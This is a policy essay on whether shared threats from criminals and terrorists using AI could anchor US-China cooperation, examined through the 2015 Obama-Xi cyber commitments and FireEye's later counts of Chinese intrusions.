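# Can common threats from non-state actors anchor US-China cooperation on AI risk?

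## The proposal to start with criminals and terrorists, and how to test it

The United States and China develop the vast majority of the world's top AI models, compete hard over them, and have agreed on little about the risks. Officials and scholars in both countries have proposed that the two governments start by working together against non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act for a government, such as criminal gangs, terrorist groups and lone attackers. The governments would cooperate against AI misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, without trying to resolve their military and commercial rivalry. Some supporters hope this would both reduce crime and provide an anchor, a lasting first area of cooperation that can support wider agreements later.

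The idea has reached both governments. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks would look for ways to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", the news site Semafor reported. By late September, the two countries had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

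Starting with criminals and terrorists is attractive partly because the other subjects are so hard. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time, recalls that the two sides needed more than a year to negotiate a short statement on keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expects little openness about nuclear and other strategic systems in the near term and would start with less sensitive matters, including terrorists' use of AI. Sun wants the two countries to think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". Sullivan also favours talks, but warns that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit".

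### How the argument runs

The proposal starts from the fact that the US and China are both vulnerable. Their power grids, banks and hospitals depend on computer networks, and Sullivan lists what a terrorist group with advanced AI might do to either country: paralyse infrastructure, build a new biological weapon, spread destabilising falsehoods, or send out cheap lethal drones. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also described both countries as potential targets in an interview with a colleague shortly before the May summit, Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*

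The next claim is that neither government gains when such an attacker succeeds. China gets nothing from a gang that shuts down an American hospital, and the gang may attack a Chinese hospital next. This claim looks very strong for contagious pathogens, which would spread across borders. It is weaker for extortion gangs because they can choose their victims, and if a gang spares one country, that country's police have less reason to act quickly. Perhaps for this reason, one contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a discussion held after the May summit, suggests biosecurity as a possible first agreement. Both countries would screen orders for synthetic DNA or put safeguards on their models.

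The third step separates the proposal from arms control, where treaties require each side to give up weapons it would rather keep. Chan says the two countries need no broad trust or strategic alignment for this proposal and can keep competing as hard as before. Bessent took a similar position in November 2026, telling reporters that the countries would keep competing on AI but had to work together to reduce the risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). History offers some support, since *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) draws on earlier cases in which dialogue and cooperation coexisted with strategic rivalry.

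A country can't fully protect itself by restricting only its own models, because malicious users can choose the least restricted model available in any country. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage". If American developers fit their models with guardrails (training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks), a would-be attacker can try a Chinese model instead, or an American one if the Chinese models are more restricted.

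All of this supports the modest conclusion that the two countries would be safer if they did some things together. The anchor claim goes further. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), argues in CISS's Chinese-language collection *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026) that where geopolitical trust is scarce, cooperation against misuse by non-state actors could become a basis for building it. Chan's case can be right even if Xiao's hope is wrong, because two governments might exchange warnings about terrorists for twenty years without trusting each other any more.

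Supporters also mean different things by "cooperation". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which the parties pursue a common goal separately and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. Patricia Kim, in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, thinks shared vulnerability should push both powers to act "in parallel", which involves much less than sharing files with each other.

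### The Brookings-Tsinghua essays

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, published on January 29, 2026, is the fullest statement of the proposal and includes doubts about it. It consists of four short essays by participants in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and CISS have run since October 2019. Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between scholars and former officials, meant to prepare or supplement talks between governments. Chan wrote the opening essay, and three other participants responded to it.

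Chan writes that anyone can use models that reach gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad and program better than nearly every human for several hundred dollars. Such models help attackers carry out familiar attacks faster and, more worryingly, let people do things they couldn't do before. He lists cyberattacks, deepfakes, phishing (messages that impersonate someone the victim trusts), biological and chemical weapons, target selection, attack planning and autonomous weapons, and is particularly concerned about biological weapons. He proposes common guidelines for releasing models, sharing information about people who try to misuse them, and emergency hotlines. In the May interview, he described the guidelines as "nonbinding" and the information as "limited", so the proposal had become more cautious, or at least more explicit about its caution, by the time presidents were about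 to discuss it.

Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, likes these measures but doubts that they are enough. He thinks they will probably work only if the major powers act with shared purpose "rather than deploying advanced technologies against one another". He ends with what he calls a provocation, that within the lifetimes of most of his readers, China and Taiwan should find a formula for living together that both can accept. This bears directly on the anchor claim. Xiao hopes that work against criminals will improve relations between the powers, but if O'Hanlon is right, those relations have to improve before the work can succeed.

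Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, calls cooperation "not only necessary but achievable" and attaches three conditions. It should deal with specific dangers, such as AI-enabled intrusion into hospital networks or help with designing pathogens, and leave out political values. It should grow in small, separate pieces, so that officials gain confidence through practice and neither side exposes much at once. It should also be compatible with development, which for Qi rules out broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. American export controls on advanced chips are a broad limit of this kind, so a Chinese negotiator could cite the last condition against them even in talks about terrorism.

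Qi also warns that the state and non-state spheres are connected. Models, data, skilled people and cloud services move across borders and between institutions, and private companies often stand between government rules and private users. He proposes involving companies, laboratories and international organisations, somewhat as public health authorities do when they monitor for epidemics. He says less about the possibility that a government might be using the non-state actor.

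Zheng Lefeng, the fourth author, calls US-China cooperation a "necessary—but far from sufficient" condition. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, which governments can guard, but AI is cheap, easy to copy and already commercial, so an attacker can look for the weakest rules anywhere in the world. Zheng would therefore use cooperation between the two countries to start a wider arrangement through the United Nations. He is optimistic about the bilateral part, arguing that the subject mainly concerns technical governance and has little to do with ideology or the balance of power between the two states.

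### Relative gains, linkage and proxies

Many political scientists would dispute that last sentence. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco tried to explain why states turn down deals that would benefit both sides. He argued that because no higher authority protects states, they worry about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with the other party. In Lieshout's summary of the argument, a state won't cooperate if it expects its partner to gain more.

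A state that minds falling behind may reject a deal that would benefit it if its partner would gain more. Let V be what the state gains, W what its partner gains, and k how much the state minds falling behind. The deal is then worth V − k(W − V) to that state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint scheme against AI-enabled fraud would save the United States $10 billion and China $14 billion. If k is 1, the scheme is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the United States, which joins. If k is 3, it is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the United States stays out.

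How much relative gains matter for AI is open to argument. Snidal showed that they impede cooperation between two states but matter less as the number of competitors grows. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Snidal added that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof. Two countries dominate AI, which is the case where relative gains most impede cooperation. But if neither country gains from a terrorist's success, there may be little temptation to cheat, and relative gains would matter less. Much then depends on whether guardrails drive customers away from the companies that build them. If they do, each government has a reason to want strict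 rules for the other country's companies and loose ones for its own.

Bucknall and colleagues describe how a rival could benefit from joint safety work. Some safety techniques also improve models' performance. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological or chemical weapon involve secret knowledge, and a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software. They also cite an encouraging case from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. This made both countries safer, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

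The fear that one side would gain more than the other has already come up in Washington. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that an AI channel with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials who support the talks say they give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for an American audience, but a Chinese official would presumably see the same insight as a disadvantage for China.

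Another worry is linkage, which means making cooperation on one issue depend on concessions or good relations on another. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls misuse by non-state actors "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation" and describes the main obstacles as more political than technical. Xiao writes that progress would be easier if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. The request sounds reasonable, but it is a form of linkage because it makes talks about terrorists depend partly on trade policy. A contributor to ChinaFile describes critics who expect Beijing to use the talks as cover for complaints about export controls. American officials tried to prevent this in September 2026 by keeping chip controls out of a proposal for an AI incident alert system, as Stanciuc (2026)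 reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Linkage can also help, since a government that wants something elsewhere may offer police cooperation in exchange, but it can later withdraw that cooperation.

Proxies are the most direct problem for the argument. A proxy is a nominally private hacker, contractor or gang that a state directs, pays or knowingly tolerates. When a proxy succeeds, its sponsor gains, so the second step of the argument fails. Chinese writing on the subject also blurs the line between private and official. In the CISS collection published by Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), Li Qiang uses "non-state actor" in its widest sense, which includes companies, universities and loose alliances of hackers, and notes reports that many such groups joined cyber operations on both sides of the war in Ukraine. American critics go further. *Red Lines* (2026),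 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats advanced Chinese AI itself as a serious threat and describes the Chinese Communist Party as collapsing the boundaries between state, military and private sector. Anyone who accepts that description will find it hard to imagine a purely private Chinese offender, and therefore hard to imagine a common enemy.

### Five questions for the record

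Chan mentions in passing that the US and China have cooperated against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, "albeit to a limited degree". Those cases, and a few related ones, are the best evidence available on whether the proposal can work. Five questions help identify what matters in each case.

*Do both sides face the same threat?* The US and China could both agree to oppose "AI misuse" and still disagree about which measures to pay for, because the term is broad. Chan's list runs from engineered pathogens to chatbots that spread malicious rumours, and two governments with very different attitudes to political speech could rank those dangers in opposite order. Almost any government will condemn terrorism in a communiqué, so the test should compare what each one spends money and police time on.

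*Do the two governments agree on who the offender is?* Governments that all oppose terrorism can still disagree when one accuses another's proxy, or when one calls a group terrorists and another calls them dissidents. The category itself is also unsettled. Kim's rogue actors include "rogue regimes" alongside terrorist groups, and one country's rogue regime may be the other's partner. Part of the problem is technical. Attribution, which means working out with stated confidence who carried out an attack and for whom, is slow and uncertain in computer networks, and attackers can plant false clues. Lu and colleagues include a warning from Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, that non-state groups could stage false-flag operations that destroy the mutual trust cooperation needs.

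*Can each country see whether the other complies?* Sullivan suggests that this is hard with AI, because inspectors could count missiles but cannot easily count algorithms or discover everything that an algorithm can do. O'Hanlon points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that made older weapons easier to monitor. Open-weight models add to the difficulty because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, and developers can hardly follow what users do with them after release. A promise to arrest a named suspect or ban a named chemical is much easier to check than a promise to "prevent misuse".

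One test is durability, meaning whether cooperation continues after a crisis elsewhere in the US-China relationship or a change of government. Cooperation during a quiet period is weak evidence of durability. Better evidence comes from what happens after a dispute over Taiwan, a round of sanctions or the arrival of a new president. It also matters which parts of the cooperation survive. Ministers may keep meeting after the useful exchange of evidence has stopped, or cancel their meetings while police officers keep answering each other's emails.

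*Does it lead to restraint between the states themselves?* This question decides whether a common threat can serve as an anchor, and it is the hardest to answer fairly. Two rival restaurants can share a night guard to prevent break-ins while either owner still sends a cousin to work in the other's kitchen and copy the recipes. A state may also hold back for reasons unrelated to cooperation against criminals, such as fear of sanctions or a reorganisation of its own spy agencies. So it isn't enough to show that restraint followed cooperation; there must also be evidence of a connection between them. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping put both into one set of cyber commitments in 2015, which included help against criminals and a promise about what their own governments would not steal.

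## The 2015 Obama-Xi cyber commitments

The American complaint that led to the commitments was about the Chinese state and had little to do with criminals. American companies were losing designs, business plans and legal strategies to commercial cyber espionage, the theft of trade secrets or intellectual property through computer networks to give companies an advantage. American officials first raised this in private meetings and got denials. They began to name China publicly in the spring of 2013, according to the September 2015 Brookings commentary *Will the United States impose cyber sanctions on China?*

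### From an accusation to an all-night meeting

By then the American security firm Mandiant had made the accusation much harder to dismiss. Its report *APT1* (2013) described intrusions into the computer networks of 141 companies in 20 industries since 2006. The intruders took 6.5 terabytes of data from one victim in ten months. Mandiant traced them to four networks in Shanghai, two of which served the district where Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had its offices. In over 97% of the 1,905 logins that Mandiant observed, the intruders used Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant concluded that they belonged to Unit 61398. The only alternative it conceded, which it thought unlikely, was that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". A month before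 the report, China's Defence Ministry had said that it was "unprofessional and groundless" to accuse the military without conclusive evidence.

In May 2014 a grand jury indicted five officers of the unit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* illustrates what the Americans meant by commercial theft. One officer allegedly stole designs for pipes and pipe supports from Westinghouse while the company was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. Another allegedly helped copy thousands of files from SolarWorld, a solar panel maker, including its correspondence with lawyers about a trade dispute. Prosecutors also alleged that the unit had assigned an officer to do programming for a state-owned company, including a "secret" database on the iron and steel industries.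 China responded to these first criminal charges by suspending its cyber talks with the United States.

Beijing had a decent reply to all this, because in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked documents about American surveillance. The reported targets included Swiss banks, European trade negotiators and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, according to an essay by Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Segal writes that many analysts expected China to reject the American distinction between spying for the state, which Washington regarded as normal, and stealing for companies.

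The sanctions threat began on April 1, 2015, when Obama signed an order that the White House (2015) published under the title *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Under it, the Treasury could now, without warning, freeze the American assets of anyone responsible for a large enough theft of trade secrets through computer networks. It could also freeze those of foreign companies that knowingly used the stolen secrets. A Chinese state-owned company with money in American banks had much more to lose from such a freeze than an officer in Shanghai had from an indictment.

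That summer the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's personnel records, disclosed two breaches that affected 22.1 million people, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Suspicion fell on China, but American officials treated the theft as ordinary spying. Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* recalls that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he "kind of salutes them for what they did". The sanctions package the administration was drafting left out the breach for the same reason, according to CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015). Washington evidently took the distinction seriously, since it kept to it even when doing so was to its disadvantage.

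The Washington Post revealed the sanctions package on August 30, less than four weeks before Xi's White House visit. Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, was unimpressed by the leak, but Beijing acted on it quickly. Ten days later Meng Jianzhu, who ran the Communist Party commission in charge of domestic security, arrived in Washington as Xi's special envoy. He met the secretary of homeland security, the director of the FBI and the national security adviser, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). The Diplomat (2015) reported that, according to China's Foreign Ministry, Meng had called for "strengthening mutual trust and cooperation" in cybersecurity. The talks ended with an all-night meeting and what an anonymous official cited by Fortune (2015) called "substantial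 agreement", and the administration held back the sanctions so that they would not overshadow Xi's visit.

Obama kept up the pressure after Meng went home. On September 16, in the White House's *Remarks to the Business Roundtable and a Question-and-Answer Session* (2015), he told executives that the United States would try to stop China from getting state secrets but understood that China would keep trying. He said industrial espionage by the Chinese government "or its proxies" was different, and that he was preparing "countervailing actions". The Los Angeles Times (2017) later reported that the Americans wanted Xi to say publicly that China would not help companies steal intellectual property, and that this demand nearly wrecked the deal because China had always denied giving such help. Xi made the pledge to business people in Seattle, and American officials said privately that they would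 not pursue sanctions.

### Four commitments

The two governments announced the result on September 25. The same four commitments appear in English in a White House fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), and in Chinese in a list of outcomes from the state news agency, Xinhua (2015).

One commitment was to help each other with investigations. Each side promised "timely responses" when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity. They also agreed to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and reduce malicious activity coming from their own territory, and to update each other on the investigations. The terms left plenty of room for refusal. Cooperation had to be consistent with each country's laws, updates would follow "as appropriate", and neither side set a deadline for responding or promised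 to arrest anyone.

In the next and best-known commitment, each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise applied to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

They also promised to work on norms, or accepted standards of behaviour, for states in cyberspace. In the English text they would "identify and promote" these norms, but the Chinese text uses the verb 制定, which means to draw up. A Chinese official could therefore expect to write new rules while an American expected to spread existing ones. Both sides welcomed a July 2015 report by a United Nations group of governmental experts and agreed to set up their own experts group.

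Finally, they created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which would meet twice a year to review how quickly and well each side answered the other's requests. China's listed participants were its ministries of public security, state security and justice and its internet regulator, but not the PLA, whose officers the United States had indicted. The first meeting took place on December 1, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). A hotline would deal with problems that arose in answering requests. The Los Angeles Times later described it as a line for emergencies such as "a potentially catastrophic series of hacks", a more ambitious purpose than the one in the text.

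Only the assistance pledge and the ministerial dialogue were mainly about criminals. In the theft pledge, each government promised to restrain itself. If a Chinese gang had robbed an American bank for its own profit, the Chinese government would not have broken that pledge, though under the assistance pledge it had agreed to help investigate. Police in both countries could also have answered every request promptly while military hackers went on copying turbine designs. People who cite 2015 as a precedent for joint work against criminals who use AI usually have the theft pledge in mind, because it got most of the attention, but the assistance pledge and the ministerial dialogue are the relevant precedents.

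Both presidents mixed government conduct with crime by others in the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Xi presented the whole package as a "joint fight against cyber crimes" and put the promise about governments in the middle of it. According to Obama, Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but asked that the Chinese government not sponsor theft and that it help enforce the law when others committed it. The two governments also classified cybersecurity differently in their published lists. The White House put it under bilateral relations, directly after the military. The Chinese list has it under global challenges, between the ivory trade and the oceans, where it looks less like a complaint about China.

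### What "knowingly support" allows

A government can comply with the theft pledge by stopping its own hackers while avoiding learning what everyone else is doing. In his Observer Research Foundation essay, Segal worried that the phrase "knowingly support" might shift the hacking from the army and the security ministry to criminal gangs or other proxies. Obama had mentioned proxies in his speech to the executives, but the word does not appear in the deal.

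A provincial security bureau might pay a contractor to collect intelligence on foreign aviation, and the contractor might also sell stolen engine designs to a Chinese manufacturer. The bureau may know about the sale, suspect it or prefer not to ask, while leaders in Beijing may know nothing. Whether the Chinese government has "knowingly" supported the theft then depends on whose knowledge counts. Neither text specifies this; the Chinese phrase, 在知情情况下支持, means roughly "to support while aware of the facts".

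The assistance pledge could have narrowed it. If the FBI sent Beijing the contractor's name and the evidence, Beijing could no longer say it didn't know. This is the deal's most promising connection between catching criminals and restraining states, but it depends on China accepting the FBI's attribution, which it had refused to do for the five officers. It also depends on whether leaving the contractor alone would count as support, which a lawyer could argue either way.

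In *Reviewing President Xi's State Visit*, Bejtlich (2015), who worked for Mandiant's owner, FireEye, told Congress that shortly before the summit Xi had denied that "the Chinese government" stole commercial secrets in any form. He suggested that Xi might not count the PLA or the Ministry of State Security as part of the government. Nobody had written down a definition that ruled out this reading, though it seems too clever, and an American president would hardly have accepted it as an excuse.

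The test of commercial purpose causes more trouble in practice. A victim can often see that somebody has copied a file, but the pledge depends on why. Much stolen technology has both military and civilian uses, as Segal points out, so if a state steals a jet engine design for its air force, the theft may fall outside the deal. If the design reaches a civilian manufacturer three years later, somebody has to prove that the state intended this from the start. The sanctions order was easier to apply because it covered hacking with the "purpose or effect" of taking secrets for competitive advantage or private gain, whether the hacker was a government officer or a criminal.

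The test also assumes a boundary between government and companies that fits the American economy much better than China's. According to an analysis in The Cipher Brief, the Chinese state controls the most important parts of the economy, so the American argument that private firms are illegitimate targets was alien to Chinese leaders. Bejtlich said the United States also spies on foreign economies, for instance to uncover bribery that hurts American business, but has a policy of not passing the results to American companies for competitive gain. China could now claim to do the same, and outsiders would have had trouble checking.

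The Chinese list also includes a broader promise in its section on technology and trade, where the two sides affirm that states should not conduct or "intentionally support" (有意支持) the theft of intellectual property to give their own companies an advantage. This promise does not mention computer networks, so on a literal reading it would also cover a bribed employee stealing blueprints. Bejtlich thought that China might respond to the cyber deal by shifting its efforts to that kind of human spying. But "intentionally" is harder to prove than "knowingly", since officials can know about a theft without wanting it.

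### What the two sides left out

The deal did not cover ordinary espionage. It would not have prohibited the theft of the American personnel files, even if that had happened after the summit. Freedom House's *Obama-Xi Agreement Will Not Resolve China Cybersecurity Threat* (2015) criticizes the deal for also leaving out attacks on journalists, human rights groups and Chinese, Tibetan and Uighur activists abroad.

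The commitments also did not cover preparation for sabotage. An intruder who enters a power station's control system and waits there has not stolen intellectual property. The UN experts' report did contain a norm against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure, but the presidents only welcomed the report, and Bejtlich noted that they had not agreed to implement its findings on the subject. Even that norm covers causing damage, not getting into position to cause it later, which may be more useful to military planners.

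The governments did not agree on any inspections, measurements or penalties either. Freedom House pointed to the lack of definitions and of any objective way to tell whether either side was keeping its word. The ministerial dialogue would review responses to requests, which officials can count, but it had no comparable procedure for the theft pledge. Obama said that the United States would be "watching carefully" and kept the sanctions order available for past and future thefts. Bejtlich expected private security companies to do most of the public checking, with reporters repeatedly asking them whether the Chinese were still hacking.

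He also told Congress that the deal did not cover companies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere. This isn't quite right, as the theft pledge sets no limit on the victim's nationality. But China made the promise to the United States, so a German company whose designs were stolen would have had to hope that Washington would complain on its behalf.

Legally, the commitments were a political understanding, and Obama himself called them a "common understanding." The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the "main consensus and outcomes" of the visit, and Conventus Law (2015) observed a few weeks later that the governments had not released any more detailed documents. On the same visit, the two governments signed a memorandum on development aid and completed annexes to their military agreements on encounters in the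 air. For cyber theft, they published only four paragraphs, with no signatures, no procedure for settling disputes and no recourse to a court.

An unsigned promise can still have some force. The law firm Akin Gump, in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, thought that the deal "effectively commits the Chinese President" and greatly raised the stakes for China. The deal also gave American officials a specific commitment, accepted by Xi in public, to cite when they complained about China's conduct. In November 2018, the American official Rob Joyce said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement (The Washington Times, 2018).

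### Why Beijing agreed

American participants mostly credit the threat of sanctions. A senior US official told Voice of America (2016) that China made its promise after the United States threatened a "significant sanctions package". The security expert Dmitri Alperovitch told PBS, "The thing that got the Chinese to the table is the threat of sanctions," and James Lewis, another expert, thought the 2014 indictments had also helped. The dates fit this explanation well, since China had denied everything for years and then sent a senior envoy ten days after the sanctions plan leaked. Still, American officials had an obvious interest in believing their threat had worked, and Chinese officials had good reason never to say so.

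It is hard to separate the effect of the sanctions threat from that of the summit. Obama had held the power to impose sanctions since April, but Beijing sent no such envoy until Xi's visit was close. The visit was important to Xi, and some Americans wanted to cancel it or reduce it to a working meeting. At the end of 2015, Segal asked whether China had made a real concession or only a tactical move to protect the visit. If protecting the visit was the main aim, Beijing had less reason to keep the promise once Xi was home. The sanctions order remained in force, but it could deter China only if Beijing believed Obama would use it. Less than two weeks after the summit, Bejtlich told Congress that he expected no sanctions for the rest of Obama's term.

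Xi also had his own reasons to control the hackers. In *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, Segal mentions the campaign against corruption, which included a clampdown on officials who used state resources for crime, and the effort to modernise the PLA and bring its cyber operations under central command. An officer who steals designs for a friend's company would undermine both efforts. According to The Cipher Brief, some observers believed that China had begun to cut back its intrusions months before the summit. If they were right, Xi promised Obama something he was already planning to do. However, the reforms don't explain why the deal was rushed in September. Most likely, sanctions and the summit determined when Xi agreed, and the reforms made it easier for him to agree.

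The wording also conceded little. China admitted nothing, and Xi had already said that his government did not steal commercial secrets. The Cipher Brief concluded that Beijing had not laid down "a costly marker", and none of the explanations it considered involved Beijing changing its mind about whether companies were fair targets. The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) asked whether Beijing had outmanoeuvred Washington. Xi got his state visit and avoided sanctions in return for a sentence he could describe as existing policy. But the Americans had a reason for wanting that sentence in public, and the difficulty of getting it suggests that Beijing attached some weight to it.

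None of these explanations gives much weight to a common criminal enemy. For the anchor argument to hold, cooperation against criminals must come first and produce enough trust for the states to restrain themselves. In 2015 the two governments agreed to both on the same day, under the threat of sanctions, a year after their cyber talks had broken down. Talk of crime probably made the deal easier to accept, because Xi could join a fight against thieves without admitting that any of them worked for the Chinese military. That framing was diplomatically useful, but it fell far short of trust. A year later Segal agreed that both countries wanted to keep cyber weapons from non-state actors, but still thought it "very difficult to convert these shared concerns into concrete cooperation".

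### The pledge spreads

Obama had told the executives that if the United States and China could agree on a process, they could "bring a lot of other countries along". For a few months this seemed to be happening. China made a similar deal with the United Kingdom in October 2015. In November the G20, which includes Russia and Brazil, accepted the norm against stealing intellectual property through computer networks. Germany expected to sign its own agreement with China in 2016. This was a diplomatic success because, as Segal notes, Washington had promoted the idea for years and got almost nowhere.

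It also made the promise harder for Beijing to treat as a private favour to Obama. Yet the G20 had no better way to check compliance than the two presidents had, and its members could endorse the norm while disagreeing about its purpose. In his speech opening China's World Internet Conference that December, Xi mentioned the theft of trade secrets alongside other cybercrimes, cyberattacks and "cyber surveillance", and criticised double standards. Segal suspected that Beijing would use the norm against the United States. Americans had wanted a rule that separated stealing for companies from spying for governments, but Xi was already grouping the two together.

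## What Chinese intrusions did after 2015

In June 2016, nine months after the summit, the American security firm FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), the first detailed count of Chinese intrusions before and after the deal. FireEye had bought Mandiant, the firm that exposed Unit 61398, and had followed many of the same hackers for years. Break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by 90% in two years, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Much of the later argument about whether the deal worked goes back to FireEye's count, which is easy to overinterpret.

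### What FireEye counted

FireEye reviewed 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or otherwise supporting Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and the spring of 2016, it found 262 compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 in 25 other places, most often Britain, Japan and Canada.

The data came from Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, from networks that FireEye monitored for clients, and from its own threat-detection products. Companies that had never dealt with FireEye would therefore mostly be missing. In *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, Porter (2017), FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, defended the sample by saying that the company's customers included over half the Fortune 500. The sample therefore covers very large companies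 well, but is less informative about a small firm with one valuable patent. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*, an outside expert objected that any talk of a rise or decline rested on a "small sample size".

FireEye never had conclusive proof of who was behind the intrusions. Its analysts linked intrusions to each other through shared tools and servers, then inferred where the hackers were and whom they worked for from evidence such as the malware's language settings, the hackers' working hours, and their choice of victims and files. An attacker could fake some of this evidence, but FireEye thought attackers would usually make mistakes that exposed the deception. Even a correct attribution to China did not establish that the government was responsible. The 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, "patriotic hackers" and criminals, and FireEye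 often could not tell how far the state directed them.

The best-known result is a chart of intrusions per month, from which news reports have taken slightly different numbers. A Washington Post report quoted in China Digital Times (2016) gives more than 60 intrusions in February 2013 and a handful in April 2016. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

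The chart's title refers to "active" compromises, so FireEye presumably counted a long intrusion in every month when the hackers were at work in it. The monthly figures can't be new break-ins, because five months at 60 would make 300 and FireEye found only 262 compromises in the whole period. The number would fall if hackers stopped breaking in, but also if victims discovered and removed intruders who had been inside for two years. Some of the decline may have come from such removals after the publicity of 2013 and 2014.

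FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, one of its analysts told FCW. Between September 2015 and June 2016, thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, and they went after commercially valuable targets. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them. Another group broke into an American software company in December 2012, came back in 2014 to package data on navigation projects, and returned in early 2016 to look at files from the same project.

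FireEye saw hackers steal passwords and prepare files for removal in these cases, but did not see them take the files out. Laura Galante, its director of threat intelligence, explained in Fortune's *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016) that investigators rarely witness the theft because they often arrive about 200 days later and depend on whatever logs the victim has kept. A hacker can also read a document on the victim's machine without copying it.

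### How much of the fall came before the deal

Three sets of published figures allow a rough calculation. A 2017 essay in The Cipher Brief reports more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, around two dozen before the deal and a handful afterwards. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) reports a peak of just over 70 a month in September 2013 and a level of 10 at the beginning of September 2015. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. The table uses 5 for both "a handful" and "fewer than five". MIT Technology Review gives no figure for 2016, so the table uses Dark Reading's.

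| Figures from | High point | Last figure before the deal | After the deal | Share of the fall already over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief | 60 (2013) | 24 (shortly before) | 5 | 36 of 55, or 65% |
| MIT Technology Review | 70 (September 2013) | 10 (early September 2015) | 5 | 60 of 65, or 92% |
| Dark Reading | 70 (April 2014) | 40 (July 2015) | 5 | 30 of 65, or 46% |

By The Cipher Brief's figures, 55% of the decline in intrusions had happened by early 2015, well before any negotiations. But the figures don't fit a single downward curve, because the count is just over 30 early in the year and 40 in July. Some of the figures may include only American victims.

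The last two rows are compatible if the count dropped from 40 to 10 between July and the start of September 2015, which would be nearly half the total decline in about two months. Reuters also reported that the steepest drop came that summer. If so, most of that drop happened before the sanctions plan leaked on August 30, so the leak can't have caused it. Xi's upcoming visit could have caused it, and FireEye suspected that somebody in Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassing news during the trip.

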